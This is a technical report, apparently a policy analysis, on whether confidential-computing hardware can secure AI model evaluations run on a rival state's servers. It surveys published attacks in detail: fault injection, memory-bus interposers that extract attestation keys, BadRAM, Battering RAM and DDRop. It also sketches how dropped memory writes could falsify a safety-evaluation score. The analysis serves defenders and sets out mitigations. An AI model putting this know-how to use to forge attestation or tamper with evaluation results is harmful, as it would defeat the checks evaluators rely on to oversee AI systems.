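Kühnapfel, Buhren and colleagues (2022), in *EM-Fault It Yourself*, tried electromagnetic pulses on the secure processor in an AMD Ryzen desktop chip. They first had to remove the metal heat spreader soldered to the chip, because it blocks the pulses. A complete scan of the surface took about 25 hours, and the first scans produced no faults. The attack worked only after they also lowered the supply voltage to just above the point where the secure processor stopped starting. They could then bypass the same signature check as in the 2021 attack, with a much higher success rate.

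### Lasers, probes and microscopes

A state laboratory could go further and open the chip's package. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026), a study of fault attacks on a security design for processors, describes two tools that can disturb individual transistors: a focused laser and a focused ion beam, which fires electrically charged atoms at a chosen spot. Murdock and colleagues cite an experiment in which a laser made a smartcard accept a malicious program.

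Other methods read the chip without making it miscalculate. In optical probing, the laboratory thins the silicon from the back and shines infrared light through it. The reflected light changes slightly with the voltage in a transistor, so it can show which bits are passing through. Researchers have extracted encryption keys from programmable logic chips this way. A laboratory can also put fine needles on exposed wires, or remove the chip's layers one by one and photograph them with an electron microscope. Some kinds of fuse look different once blown, so the photographs may show the stored bits.

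Server processors are harder targets than a typical smartcard because their transistors are much smaller, they have many more layers of wiring, and the attacker must first find the right circuit among billions of transistors. But Shen and Qin have published where Milan's firmware finds the root seed, so a laboratory that located the matching fuses would have only 256 bits to read. No researcher has publicly shown such a reading on a modern server processor, but a state laboratory that managed it would probably not publish.

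### Measuring power and radiation

A chip's power use and radio emissions depend slightly on the data it is processing. An attacker who records these signals over many encryptions with the same key can average out the other activity and work out the key. This has long been a standard attack on smartcards. Measurements of a server processor are noisier because many cores work at once, although a host can keep the other cores idle.

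The host may not need a probe to measure the processor's power use. Shen and Qin cite PwrLeak (2023), an attack on AMD's SEV that used the processor's own power reports, which ordinary system software can read. Built-in reports update much less often than laboratory instruments take readings, so a host with probes could record finer detail. GPUs can also leak information through their power use.

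Fresh keys for each run are a good defence here, because the attacker has fewer recordings of each key in use to average. They do not protect the attestation key, which stays the same until the firmware changes.

### Why the damage to the chip may not matter

The table separates results on server processors from those on desktop processors and simpler chips.

| Method | Server processors | Desktop processors and simpler chips | Physical trace |
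|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage, from software | Errors in an SGX enclave on a Xeon | RSA and AES keys from Intel Core chips | None |
| Voltage, through wires | Attestation secrets from AMD EPYC, Zen 1 to Zen 3 | RSA and AES keys from Intel Core chips | Marks on the circuit board |
| Electromagnetic pulses | No public result | Bypassed signature check on AMD Ryzen | Removed or refitted heat spreader |
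| Power measurement | Secrets from AMD SEV through built-in reports | Keys from smartcards | None, unless the host adds probes |
| Lasers and optical probing | No public result | Keys from programmable chips, faults in smartcards | Opened package |
| Imaging layer by layer | No public result | Stored data from simpler chips | Destroyed chip |

An attack that destroys the chip can't be used to spy on an evaluation in progress, and an inspector would see that the processor was missing. But if the laboratory recovers the attestation secret before destroying the chip, the host can keep signing reports from any computer as if they came from that chip. Buhren and Krachenfels stress that AMD's scheme sets no limit on how long these keys remain valid.

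An assessor should therefore ask who has had access to the chip since it left the factory. If the other state accepts reports from any genuine AMD processor, the host can buy a hundred and ruin ninety-nine, because the attack only has to work on one. Accepting only one registered chip prevents this, but registration doesn't help if the host had that chip for a few days before it was registered. A voltage glitch leaves the processor undamaged, and the host can move it to an unmodified circuit board afterwards, so an inspection on the day of the evaluation may find nothing. Seals and guards have to protect the chip from the moment of purchase.

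### How far the defences go

Voltage locks, such as Intel's fix for Plundervolt, stop attacks that use the locked setting, but not attacks by a host that controls the voltage regulator. Encrypting or signing the processor's requests to the regulator would not help much, since the host could replace the regulator. Moving the regulator into the processor package would make the attack harder, but the regulator's power would still come from outside, and electromagnetic pulses would still reach the chip.

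A glitch detector, common in smartcards, measures the voltage on the chip and stops the processor if the voltage falls too low. The voltage readings that Chen and colleagues examined in Intel's processors update only about a thousand times a second, so a drop lasting 20 microseconds would coincide with a reading about 2% of the time. A useful detector therefore needs its own fast circuit. An NVIDIA patent describes a chip whose separately powered parts monitor one another. Buhren and Krachenfels consider this promising, but warn that a given detector might miss glitches of some shapes. An evaluator state should ask the vendor which detectors a processor has and whether they also protect its security co-processor during start-up.

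Software can detect faults by doing important calculations twice and comparing the results. Chen and colleagues found that the same fault was very unlikely to occur twice in neighbouring instructions. Repeating calculations is practical for signatures and for adding up the score, but repeating the whole evaluation would roughly double the computation. Repetition also doesn't protect the secure processor, which runs AMD's code.

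Chip designers can also use a physically unclonable function, which derives the secret key from tiny manufacturing differences between chips. There are then no fuses to photograph, and opening the package may change the key. But the chip must still compute the key to use it, and an attacker who has taken over the secure processor, as in the 2021 attack, might read it then.

Shen and Qin discuss mixing a hash of the firmware into the attestation key. This would help more against false firmware, because altered firmware would receive a key that AMD had never certified. But AMD could then no longer issue several firmware releases under one version number, or let a newer release produce keys for an older one. Two states with a few dedicated machines could easily accept those limits, but only AMD can make the change.

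The most ambitious defence is an enclosure that erases its secrets when someone tries to open it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting an AI chip, its memory and a separate supervising processor inside such an enclosure. If a sensor detected tampering, the enclosure would erase all secrets, including the key that signs reports, and could also disable the chip permanently. This would address the main weakness of today's processors, because the host would lose the key by trying to reach it. The sensors would have to work even when the machine was unplugged, and both states would have to trust whoever built them.

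Petrie and colleagues intend the enclosure to withstand attacks by states, but they expect that early versions may have to compromise on security. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protection against tampering by state-level attackers as an open challenge. Two states that want to run an evaluation on today's servers would have to put the whole machine in a guarded enclosure of their own.

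## Checking for devices that read the memory bus

A host can record what the processor sends to memory, without damaging the processor, by using an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its socket. A passive interposer copies the signals to a recording instrument without changing them, so the enclave runs normally and its attestation report is correct.

### What crosses the wires

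A program's data travels between the processor and the memory modules only when the caches cannot supply or hold it. The memory controller then sends a command over one group of wires, and the data travels over another. The command specifies the operation and the bank, row and column in the module. The processor encrypts an enclave's data but not the command, because ordinary memory modules cannot decrypt an address.

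For each of these accesses, an observer learns which 64-byte line the enclave used and the ciphertext it contained. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2019) calculates that at a common speed of DDR4, the previous type of server memory, the bus carries about 4.8 gigabytes of addresses and 19.2 gigabytes of data per second. At that data rate, recording all the data on one module's wires during a two-hour evaluation would take about 138 terabytes, which a state could easily store.

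The caches hide many accesses from the observer, but the host's operating system can force an enclave's data onto the bus by pushing it out of the caches.

### How repeated ciphertexts become a dictionary

Because Intel's and AMD's server processors encrypt memory deterministically, an observer on the bus can match repeated ciphertexts to the values behind them.

A program that signs messages with an elliptic-curve signature picks a new secret number $k$ for each signature and multiplies a point on the curve by $k$. To save time, it can first compute sixteen multiples of the point and store them in a table as entries 0 to 15. It then goes through $k$ four bits at a time and fetches the entry those bits select.

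The program always fills the table in the same order, so the observer can number the sixteen ciphertexts as they go to memory. When the program later fetches an entry, the same ciphertext crosses the bus again. With shortened, invented ciphertexts, three fetches might look like this:

| Fetch | Secret bits of $k$ | Entry fetched | Ciphertext on the bus | Observer's dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
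| 1 | 1011 | 11 | 9F | 9F is entry 11, so 1011 |
| 2 | 0010 | 2 | C4 | C4 is entry 2, so 0010 |
| 3 | 1011 | 11 | 9F | 9F is entry 11, so 1011 |

Each fetch reveals $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits, so an observer learns all of a 256-bit $k$ after 64 fetches without breaking the encryption.

Anyone who knows $k$ can work out the private key. Let $h$ be the hash of the message, $r$ and $s$ the two parts of the signature, and $n$ a public constant. The private key $d$ then satisfies

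$$s \cdot k \equiv h + r \cdot d \pmod{n}$$

The sign $\equiv$ means that both sides leave the same remainder when divided by $n$. With toy values of $n = 17$, $h = 4$, $r = 3$ and $s = 5$, if the observer has found that $k = 5$, then $3d$ must leave the same remainder as $25 - 4 = 21$, which is 4. The only number below 17 that works is $d = 7$, so one signature is enough to find $d$ once the observer knows $k$.

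In this simple version, the address alone would reveal which entry the program fetched. Reading all sixteen entries every time prevents this, but the program still has to store the chosen entry somewhere, and the same ciphertext appears there whenever the program chooses the same entry again.

The method cannot decode a full block of unpredictable data. The processor encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, so such a block has $2^{128}$ possible values, far too many for a dictionary. A block of model weights holds sixteen weights at one byte each, and the software normally writes it once and leaves it unchanged. Recording the bus would therefore not give the host a readable copy of the weights. The host would target the keys instead, because programs process them in small pieces.

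### From $170,000 to under $1,000

In 2020, Lee and colleagues presented Membuster, the first attack to defeat an enclave in practice by reading the bus. They attacked the original SGX, whose encryption changed with every write. A dictionary of ciphertexts would therefore have been useless, so they used only the addresses. From a single run, they recovered most of the sensitive data in a spell checker and in Memcached, a program that keeps database entries in memory. They altered Intel's SGX driver so that more of the useful accesses reached the bus, but they did not interrupt the enclave. They knew of no reliable way to detect or prevent the attack with existing measures on the chip.

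Lee and colleagues surveyed analysers that cost up to $170,000 to buy, but they also listed analysers for rent at $6,500 and $8,000 a month. Renting made the attack less expensive than the $170,000 price suggested, though people who defended enclaves later cited that price as a reason not to worry.

Two attacks in the autumn of 2025 used much cheaper equipment and read the ciphertexts:

| | Membuster | WireTap | TEE.fail |
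|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 2020 | September 2025 | October 2025 |
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Equipment | $170,000 to buy, or from $6,500 a month | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Enclaves attacked | Original SGX | Server SGX | SGX, TDX and AMD SEV-SNP |
| What the device read | Addresses | Ciphertexts | Ciphertexts |
| Result | Data from two programs | An SGX attestation key | Intel's certification key, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
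| Time to extract Intel's key | Not attempted | Under 45 minutes | About 15 minutes |

The times come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer who builds networks of enclaves. WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, targeted Intel's third-generation Xeon servers. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the researchers built the interposer from second-hand electronics and slowed the memory traffic so they could record it.

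That slowdown helps explain the fall in price. An outsider recording a server's memory traffic at full speed would need an instrument as fast as the memory. A host can lower the memory speed, decide where the enclave's data goes and pause the enclave at the right moment, so an old, slow instrument is enough.

A state could always have afforded the $170,000, so the lower price matters mostly because it lets other people carry out the attack, such as a technician at a third-party host. More worryingly, a state could have extracted keys for years before anyone published the method, because Intel's deterministic server design dates from 2021 and suitable analysers were already on sale by then. No public evidence shows that one did, but the theft would have left no trace in the attestation reports.

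### How TEE.fail took Intel's certification key

Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe TEE.fail as the first interposer attack on DDR5 server memory. They used second-hand equipment, simple hand tools and an outdated analyser not designed for this purpose.

The researchers' device could watch only one memory channel. Intel requires at least eight memory modules to enable SGX or TDX, which makes sixteen channels with DDR5. The researchers therefore modified the operating system to place the target data on the watched channel and force it out of the caches. The modified system also used page faults to control when the enclave ran, so that each part of the recording matched a known step in the program. A state with a larger budget could watch every channel and would depend less on these techniques.

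Chuang and colleagues attacked the Provisioning Certification Enclave, a small Intel program that holds the machine's certification key. Both SGX and TDX attestation depend on this key. The team built a dictionary like the one in the example above and used it to recover the key from a single signing operation.

The machine was fully patched, and Intel's verification software rated it "UpToDate", the highest level. Chuang and colleagues describe this as the first complete extraction of an attestation key from a TDX system with that rating. Researchers stole keys from SGX in 2018, 2020 and 2022 through flaws that Intel could patch afterwards, but this attack exploits memory encryption that is working as Intel designed it.

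The researchers used the certification key to certify their own attestation keys, then signed SGX and TDX reports with any content they liked. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, one forged TDX report passed verification as "UpToDate" even though its measurements were nonsensical.

Better protection for Intel's own enclaves would not be enough. Chuang and colleagues took a private key used to set up encrypted connections from Secret Network's enclave, and they did not need the certification key to get it. In an AI evaluation, the enclave uses a similar key to receive the decryption keys for the weights and the tests. A host that read this private key could recover both decryption keys from messages it had relayed.

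### Signing keys from an AMD machine with ciphertext hiding on

AMD's ciphertext hiding and the fixed value that Intel's servers return to ordinary software both work inside the processor, so they do not stop an interposer.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on an AMD server with Zen 5 processors and ciphertext hiding switched on. They extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine running OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. OpenSSL's signing code is "constant-time", meaning that its running time and memory accesses don't depend on the key. As in the example, this hides the address but not the repeated values.

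The result on AMD is narrower than the one on Intel. The researchers took keys belonging to software inside the virtual machine but did not report taking AMD's own attestation key. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) names SGX and TDX as designs that keep the attestation key in main memory, where an interposer can reach it. On AMD's processors, a separate secure processor signs the attestation reports.

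This difference is less reassuring for an evaluation than it might seem. The agreed software signs the final score with the kind of key the researchers extracted, and a host that holds this key can sign a different score. Using a new key for each run would help only if the attack needed several signatures from the same key, and on Intel's processors it needed only one.

### Why one key lets any computer pose as an enclave

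A verifier never sees the machine. It receives a report, a signature and a chain of certificates, and it performs calculations on them:

1. Intel's root key has signed the certificate for the machine's certification key.
2. The certification key has signed the attestation key.
3. The attestation key has signed the report.
4. The report contains the expected measurement and the random numbers that the verifier has just sent.

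A host that has the certification key can make the last three true on any computer, even one with no enclave hardware. The first is already true, because Intel issued the certificate while the key was secret. The random numbers don't prevent the forgery, because the host receives them and copies them into the forged report.

Sakurai points out that the vendor's certificate ties a stolen key to the chip it came from, so every report forged with that key appears to come from that chip. This matters most for open networks. WireTap advised such networks not to admit operators on the basis of a valid report alone, and many now check where a machine is or accept only listed processors.

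Registering one machine in advance does not solve the problem in a hosted evaluation, because the host can open that machine.

### How far revocation helps

Once someone discovers that a key has been stolen, the vendor can revoke its certificate, and verifiers that check the vendor's list will then reject reports signed with that key. The theft may be hard to detect, because a passive interposer alters nothing that the reports record, and a state that had stolen a key for use in evaluations would use it sparingly. Sakurai warns that the vendor may take time to act even after a theft is reported. Two states that keep their own list of accepted machines can act faster by removing the chip from it. Neither revoking the certificate nor removing the chip recovers weights or tests that an owner has already released.

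After a software flaw, raising the version number gives each updated machine a new key. This does not protect against an interposer, because the host can repeat the attack on the updated machine in about 15 minutes.

A factory reset may be more useful. The engineer's essay explains that resetting SGX gives a server a new platform identity. If the two states then accept only the new identity, reports signed with a key stolen earlier will fail. The order of events is important:

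- The states put the machine under joint guard and check that there is no device in its memory sockets.
- They reset it and register the new identity.
- They keep the guard in place until the evaluation ends, because anyone who gets access in between can steal the new key.

Elod raised the same problem on Intel's user forum in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*. An attacker could take the key months or years before installation, for instance from a second-hand processor, and use it later. Elod asked whether Intel supports a reset combined with a physical audit and a locked enclosure, and how long Intel takes to reject a leaked key.

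A reset might not replace a stolen key on a server with a single processor package, because such a server derives its certification key from the chip's fuses, which a reset cannot change. The states should find out from Intel whether this applies to the exact server they plan to use.

### What the vendors answered

As described earlier, Intel and AMD both replied that their enclaves are not meant to protect against physical attacks, and AMD plans no mitigation. Intel's announcement lists the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon and the Xeon 6 as affected by TEE.fail. WireTap affects the third generation, so the two attacks together cover every Xeon server generation with TDX and the one before it.

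Intel also suggests that the owner of a machine could show which platform certificates it holds, so that a customer knows who is physically protecting the machine. This is reasonable when the owner is a cloud company the customer trusts. Knowing who the owner is doesn't protect the customer when the owner is a rival state, because that state is the party most likely to attack the machine.

Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it could not change the memory encryption engine in current processors through microcode, and they expect interposers to remain a threat for the foreseeable future. The affected machines will therefore stay vulnerable for as long as they are in use. Sakurai, who works at a confidential-computing company, considers it unrealistic as of 2026 to wait for a robust hardware fix.

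Software can provide some protection by making sure that encrypted data is random enough, a measure mentioned in SC Media's summary of WireTap. If the signing program in the example stored 64 new random bits in the same block as each piece of secret data, each of the sixteen values would have $2^{64}$ possible ciphertexts, and the dictionary would be useless. The two states could require such code for the keys in their agreed software. The code would use more memory and run more slowly, but this would hardly affect a program that signs one result. The states cannot change Intel's certification enclave this way, because only Intel can sign a new version of it.

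### What a repair in hardware would cost

The repair is well understood, because the original SGX already had it. The processor keeps a version number for each 64-byte line of memory and raises it at every write. *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024) gives the formula for this type of encryption:

$$\text{ciphertext} = \text{data} \oplus \text{AES}(\text{address},\ \text{version number})$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means the processor combines the two sides bit by bit. The version number changes at every write, so writing the same data to the same address produces a different ciphertext each time. The signing program would also have to write a new copy before each use, because reading a line twice with no write in between would still show the same ciphertext.

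Storing an 8-byte version number for every 64 bytes of data adds 12.5% to the memory needed. For 512 gigabytes of protected memory, that is 64 gigabytes.

Version numbers alone would defeat a passive observer, but not a device that can also write to memory. Such a device could restore an old version number and make the processor use it again. Two pieces of data encrypted with the same address and version number give

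$$\text{ciphertext}_1 \oplus \text{ciphertext}_2 = \text{data}_1 \oplus \text{data}_2$$

so anyone who knew one of them could compute the other. To prevent this, the original SGX protected its version numbers with check values and a tree of counters. Lee and colleagues report that, of the 128 megabytes reserved for enclaves on such a chip, programs could use at most 93.5. The rest, a little over a quarter, went to counters, check values and other bookkeeping.

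The tree also slows memory access. Extending it to cover 512 gigabytes instead of 256 megabytes would add four levels, and in the worst case a single access could require a separate read from memory at each level. Current servers avoid those reads, and according to Johnson and colleagues, the only remaining delay is a small one on each access for encryption.

Newer designs might have less overhead. *Secure Scattered Memory*, a research proposal that splits data into shares, reports running about 10% slower than the encryption in today's servers while also protecting against replay. Two states that ran a few evaluations a year could easily accept losing a tenth of the speed and a quarter of the memory. A cloud company with a hundred thousand servers might not, and vendors design their processors for the cloud market.

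Intel already uses stronger encryption elsewhere in the same machines. Johnson and colleagues explain that the link between two processors in one server uses counter-based encryption, with protection against changes and replay. This adds much less overhead on a link than in memory, because the two ends only need to count the messages in transit instead of storing a number for every line of memory.

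Better encryption of the data would still leave the addresses readable, and Membuster used only the addresses. Lee and colleagues note that hiding the addresses in hardware would require memory modules that can decrypt them, which could be expensive. The alternative is software whose memory accesses don't depend on the secret data, but this slows programs down considerably. In an evaluation, the slowdown is most worth accepting in the tokeniser and the marking program, where the pattern of addresses could reveal the tests.

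## Checking for devices that alter memory traffic

An interposer can also change the traffic it carries. This exploits a second weakness in today's servers, the lack of freshness protection that Intel and AMD accepted to allow larger enclaves. If a host redirects or suppresses a write, the enclave may keep using the old contents, which still decrypt correctly.

Jesse De Meulemeester of KU Leuven in Belgium and several co-authors have published three attacks of this kind since December 2024: BadRAM, Battering RAM and DDRop. Battering RAM defeats the vendors' defence against BadRAM, and DDRop works on newer memory where Battering RAM fails.

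### BadRAM: a module that misreports its size

A small chip on every memory module stores the module's size, which the firmware reads when the machine starts. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) changed the stored size to make the module appear larger than it was.

Suppose a module has eight locations, numbered 0 to 7, but reports sixteen. The processor then sends four-bit addresses, while the module uses only the last three bits:

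| Address | In binary | Location the module uses | Owner, according to the processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0101 | 5 | Enclave |
| 13 | 1101 | 5 | Host |

The processor checks who may use an address before the request leaves the chip. It blocks the host from address 5 but allows it to use address 13, an alias that reaches the same memory location. The host sees only ciphertext through the alias, and it can't write a value of its choice without the enclave's key. But it can copy the ciphertext and put it back later, which is a replay attack.

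The equipment cost about $10, and the attacker needed access to the module only once. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* adds that an attacker may not need physical access, because privileged software can change the entry if the module does not lock it.

The most serious result was false attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP. The host first starts the agreed virtual machine and records the encrypted memory that holds its measurement. It then starts an altered version and replaces the new measurement with the recorded one, as *AMD’s trusted execution environment blown wide open by new BadRAM attack* describes. The secure processor signs a report containing the agreed measurement, so both states would send their keys to the altered software.

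BadRAM was less effective against Intel's enclaves. Server SGX and TDX resisted it because Intel's firmware already searched for aliases at start-up. On the original SGX, according to heise online's *BadRAM*, the attack revealed only the pattern of an enclave's writes. Replay failed there because that version protected freshness.

AMD then added a similar search to its firmware for third- and fourth-generation EPYC processors. A bit in the attestation report shows that the search "has completed since the last system reset" and found no aliases. Two states should require that bit to be set, but it covers only the memory's state at start-up, and the host still has physical possession of the machine afterwards.

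### Battering RAM: redirecting addresses after the check

In May 2025, De Meulemeester and colleagues asked whether someone could change the memory layout between the check and its later use. In September 2025, a team that included De Meulemeester published Battering RAM, which does this.

The device is an interposer for DDR4 memory and costs about $50. Its simple switches can change an address on its way to the module. During start-up the switches leave every address alone, so the firmware finds no aliases. Later the host turns them on, and the interposer redirects protected addresses to locations the host controls. On an AMD machine the bit in the attestation report would stay set, because nobody has restarted the machine.

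The Hacker News reports different results for the two vendors:

- On AMD, the attack got around the BadRAM fix and could again insert a hidden way into a virtual machine without spoiling its attestation.
- On Intel's server SGX, it could read an enclave's data in plaintext and write plaintext into the enclave. All enclaves on such a processor share one memory key, so ciphertext recorded from a victim can decrypt correctly in an enclave that the host wrote itself. Intel acknowledges that an attacker could use this to reach SGX attestation keys.

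KU Leuven says that the attack can be carried out without leaving a trace and that the flaw is in the hardware architecture. The researchers told SecurityWeek that no software or firmware update can fix the flaw.

Intel suggested one protection, the cryptographic integrity mode, which adds a check value to each line of memory. But Intel offers this mode on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores, while Battering RAM affected the third generation, so the owner of a vulnerable machine would have had to replace it to use this mode.

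Newer servers were safe from Battering RAM because they use DDR5 memory, which sends commands in a new format that makes switching addresses impractical. Two states could therefore avoid the attack by choosing DDR5 machines. This would also exclude AMD's Milan processors, which they have other reasons to refuse.

### DDRop: writes that never arrive

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to alter DDR5 traffic without changing any address. A memory command carries a parity bit, a simple check for transmission errors. If the check fails, the module discards the command and signals an error to the processor. The DDRop interposer makes the check fail for a write and blocks the error signal. The module discards the write and keeps the old data, while the processor continues as if the write had succeeded.

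The parts cost the team $159 per device for a batch of ten, not counting research and assembly. The host can install the device in minutes and run the rest of the attack from software. The attack requires control of the hypervisor and the boot firmware, which a hosting state has. The researchers have released the board designs and the attack code, so a third-party host wouldn't have to develop its own.

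DDRop runs at the memory's normal speed, so measuring that speed would not reveal it. The interposer in the TEE.fail attack, which only observed memory traffic, had to slow the memory down, which an alert inspector might notice.

According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers consider it the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system rather than only read its data. It works through a second virtual machine that belongs to the host:

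1. The host's virtual machine fills a page of its own memory with numbers that would make sense as page-table entries.
2. The host asks the TDX module, Intel's trusted program, to turn that page into a new page table for the same virtual machine. The module writes blank entries over the old contents.
3. The interposer drops those writes. TDX encrypts a virtual machine's page tables with the same key as its data, so the old numbers decrypt into working entries.
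4. The host's virtual machine can now direct its own reads and writes to any physical address in the server.

De Meulemeester and colleagues report that this part of the attack succeeds every time. The attack does not require a flaw in the victim's software, and the agreed software cannot easily prevent it because an attestation report describes only one virtual machine, not the others on the same host.

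### Switching a running machine into debug mode

TDX keeps each virtual machine's settings in a control structure in memory. One bit in that structure determines whether the host may use Intel's debugging commands to read and write the machine's data. The bit is off in normal use, and both states would check that it is off before releasing their keys.

The host's virtual machine can overwrite the block that contains this bit. It cannot choose the new value, because it writes with its own key and the processor reads the block with the victim's. The block therefore decrypts to random-looking noise, in which the debug bit is on half the time. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is

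$$1 - 0.5^5 \approx 97\%$$

The attempts are independent only if the host writes a different value each time, because the encryption is deterministic and the same value would produce the same noise.

The consequences of five attempts depend on what a failure does to the victim. The researchers saved the original ciphertext and restored it after a success, and a host could presumably do the same after a failure. But the noise may also corrupt other settings in the block, and the virtual machine could crash if the processor uses one of them before the host restores the ciphertext. If every failure caused a crash, the host would lose one run on average before it succeeded.

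That might deter a host if the states count unexplained aborts against it. But the host could make its attempts after the virtual machine has produced its attestation report and before either state has released a key. If the virtual machine crashed then, the host would only have to restart it. The states should therefore count the reports that the host requests as well as the keys they release.

Once the bit is on, the host can use the debugging commands to read the victim's memory in plaintext. In an evaluation, this would include the weights and tests held in the processor's memory and the key that signs the result. After the host restores the original block, the victim continues to run and its attestation status is unchanged.

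### Forging a launch measurement

In the second demonstration, the host attacks a virtual machine that it has started itself with software of its choice. It uses the false page table to reach the machine's control structure and replaces the launch measurement with the agreed one. The keys match this time, so the host can write the exact value it wants. When the virtual machine requests a report, the TDX module returns a valid one containing the false measurement.

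For the two states, DDRop's forgery is as bad as a stolen attestation key but easier to prevent. The forgery requires the interposer to be in the machine when the host changes the measurement, whereas a stolen key still works after the thief has removed the interposer. Inspecting the machine just before start-up and guarding it continuously afterwards would prevent the forgery.

Revoking certificates would not help during the evaluation, because the report comes from the registered machine and carries its genuine signature.

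### Intel's two integrity modes, and AMD

Logical integrity is the default mode in TDX. *Intel TDX Security and Side Channels* explains that this mode tracks private memory with one owner bit. The bit records that a TDX virtual machine wrote a line, but not which virtual machine, so a TDX virtual machine controlled by the host can overwrite a victim's line and still pass the check.

In cryptographic integrity mode, if the host's virtual machine overwrites a victim's line, the check fails when the processor next reads that line for the victim. This blocks the debug attack but not the forged measurement, because there the host's virtual machine changes data under its own key. The check also does not detect a dropped write, because the old data and its check value remain and still match.

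| Enclave | BadRAM | Battering RAM | DDRop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | False attestation, until AMD's firmware fix | The same on DDR4, despite the fix | Interference with protected virtual machines |
| Intel server SGX | Resisted | Read and changed enclave data on DDR4 | Affected |
| Intel TDX, logical integrity | Resisted | No attack shown | Victim switched into debug mode, forged measurement |
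| Intel TDX, cryptographic integrity | Resisted | No attack shown | Forged measurement |

The DDRop result for AMD is less specific than the ones for Intel. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that dropped writes can interfere with AMD's virtual machines, but both demonstrations above depend on how Intel's TDX builds its page tables. This difference is not a good reason to prefer AMD, because its memory encryption provides neither integrity nor freshness against a device on the bus.

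Two states that use TDX should still require its cryptographic integrity mode, because it protects a genuine virtual machine from the debug attack. They should also ask Intel how a remote verifier can confirm that the mode is on. The mode alone would not protect the weights from a hosting state, which could forge a measurement and receive the key to the weights.

### Changing a score without stealing a key

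A host with a passive interposer must extract a key and sign with it to falsify a result. An active interposer can change what happens inside the genuine enclave, which will then sign the false result itself.

Suppose a model passes a 500-question evaluation if it gives at most ten harmful answers. The evaluation program keeps a count in memory and updates it after each harmful answer. If the model gives twelve harmful answers but the interposer drops two of the updates, the count ends at ten and the model passes, even though the measurement, the software and the signature are all genuine.

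This would be hard because the processor normally keeps a frequently updated counter in its cache. The host would have to force the count out to memory and make the processor read it back before the next update. The host would also have to know where the count is stored and which answers were harmful. The page-fault and cache attacks described earlier could reveal some of this. Nobody has published such an attack on an evaluation score, but *CacheWarp* used software alone to undo writes on AMD processors in a similar way. AMD has since fixed the flaw.

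A recount by the evaluator state would defeat this trick. The agreed software could also keep several copies of the count in different forms and stop if they differ, so that the host would have to drop several matching writes. Neither measure helps against the two TDX attacks. With debug mode on, the host could change the answers as well as the total, and with a forged measurement it can replace the whole program.

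### Why each fix led to another attack

AMD's firmware update stopped BadRAM by adding a start-up check that detects the aliases the attack creates, so a host now has to build or buy an interposer instead of reprogramming a memory module for $10. DDR5's new command format then made the $50 interposer obsolete by obstructing its method of creating aliases. But neither change lets the processor recognise old data, so the researchers only had to find another way to supply it.

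The vendors had some warning. Google's 2023 review of TDX listed control structures, which DDRop attacks, among the targets for memory corruption under logical integrity. By October 2025, the security company Fortanix had also told Intel about a possible attack using an interposer that could replay data.

### What full protection would require

A complete repair has to add the age of the data to the check value of cryptographic integrity mode:

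$$\text{check value} = F_{\text{key}}(\text{ciphertext},\ \text{address},\ \text{version number})$$

Here $F$ is a function that nobody can compute without the key, and the version number rises with every write. Suppose the processor writes version 8 of a line and the interposer drops the write. Memory still holds version 7 with its check value. When the processor reads the line and checks it against version 8, the check fails and the machine can stop. The same check would also fail if the host restored an old copy.

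An interposer could also drop the update to a version number held in ordinary memory, so the processor would again need something like the original SGX's tree of counters. In a 2025 comparison of five enclave designs by De Meulemeester and colleagues, only the original SGX protected freshness. Arm's CCA protected neither integrity nor freshness, so switching to it would not have solved the problem.

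The same comparison credited TDX with integrity protection, but a year later DDRop broke that protection in the default mode. A host could also combine dropped writes with the false page tables, so protection against altered data is not a substitute for protection against old data.

De Meulemeester and colleagues name one alternative to stronger cryptography, integrating the memory closely with the processor. The host would then have no socket for an interposer and would have to open the package. However, the owner couldn't add or replace memory, and the package would limit its capacity. These drawbacks matter less to two states that buy a few machines for a known workload than to a cloud company, but the states would still need a vendor that makes such a processor with enclave support.

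## Checking the graphics processors that run the model

The attacks described so far target the main processor and its memory. But during an evaluation, the GPUs' memory holds the complete weights in usable form. NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode is meant to prevent the host from accessing the weights there.

### From the confidential virtual machine into the GPU

Once the agreed software has decrypted the weights inside the confidential virtual machine, they are in main memory under the processor's deterministic encryption.

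The GPU cannot read that memory, because the processor keeps devices out of the virtual machine's private pages. NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, therefore encrypts the weights again with a key it shares with the GPU. It puts the ciphertext in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the host can also read. The GPU fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its plug-in devices. It decrypts the weights into a region of its own memory that a firewall in the GPU blocks the host from accessing.

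This second encryption is stronger than the processor's memory encryption because it includes a counter $i$ that rises with every message:

$$(\text{ciphertext}_i,\ \text{tag}_i) = \text{AES-GCM}(\text{key},\ i,\ \text{data}_i)$$

The same data encrypts to a different ciphertext each time, so an observer cannot build a dictionary matching ciphertexts to data. The tag reveals any change to a message. As Nertney and Mandakolathur explain, the receiver decrypts with its own count, so a replayed message fails the check. An interposer on the PCIe link is therefore much less useful to an attacker than one on the memory bus.

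*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that the protection reduced speed by about 1% to 3% when a well-configured system answered prompts. Each GPU received encrypted data at about 10 gigabytes per second. At that rate, eight GPUs loading in parallel could receive a trillion one-byte weights in about 13 seconds.

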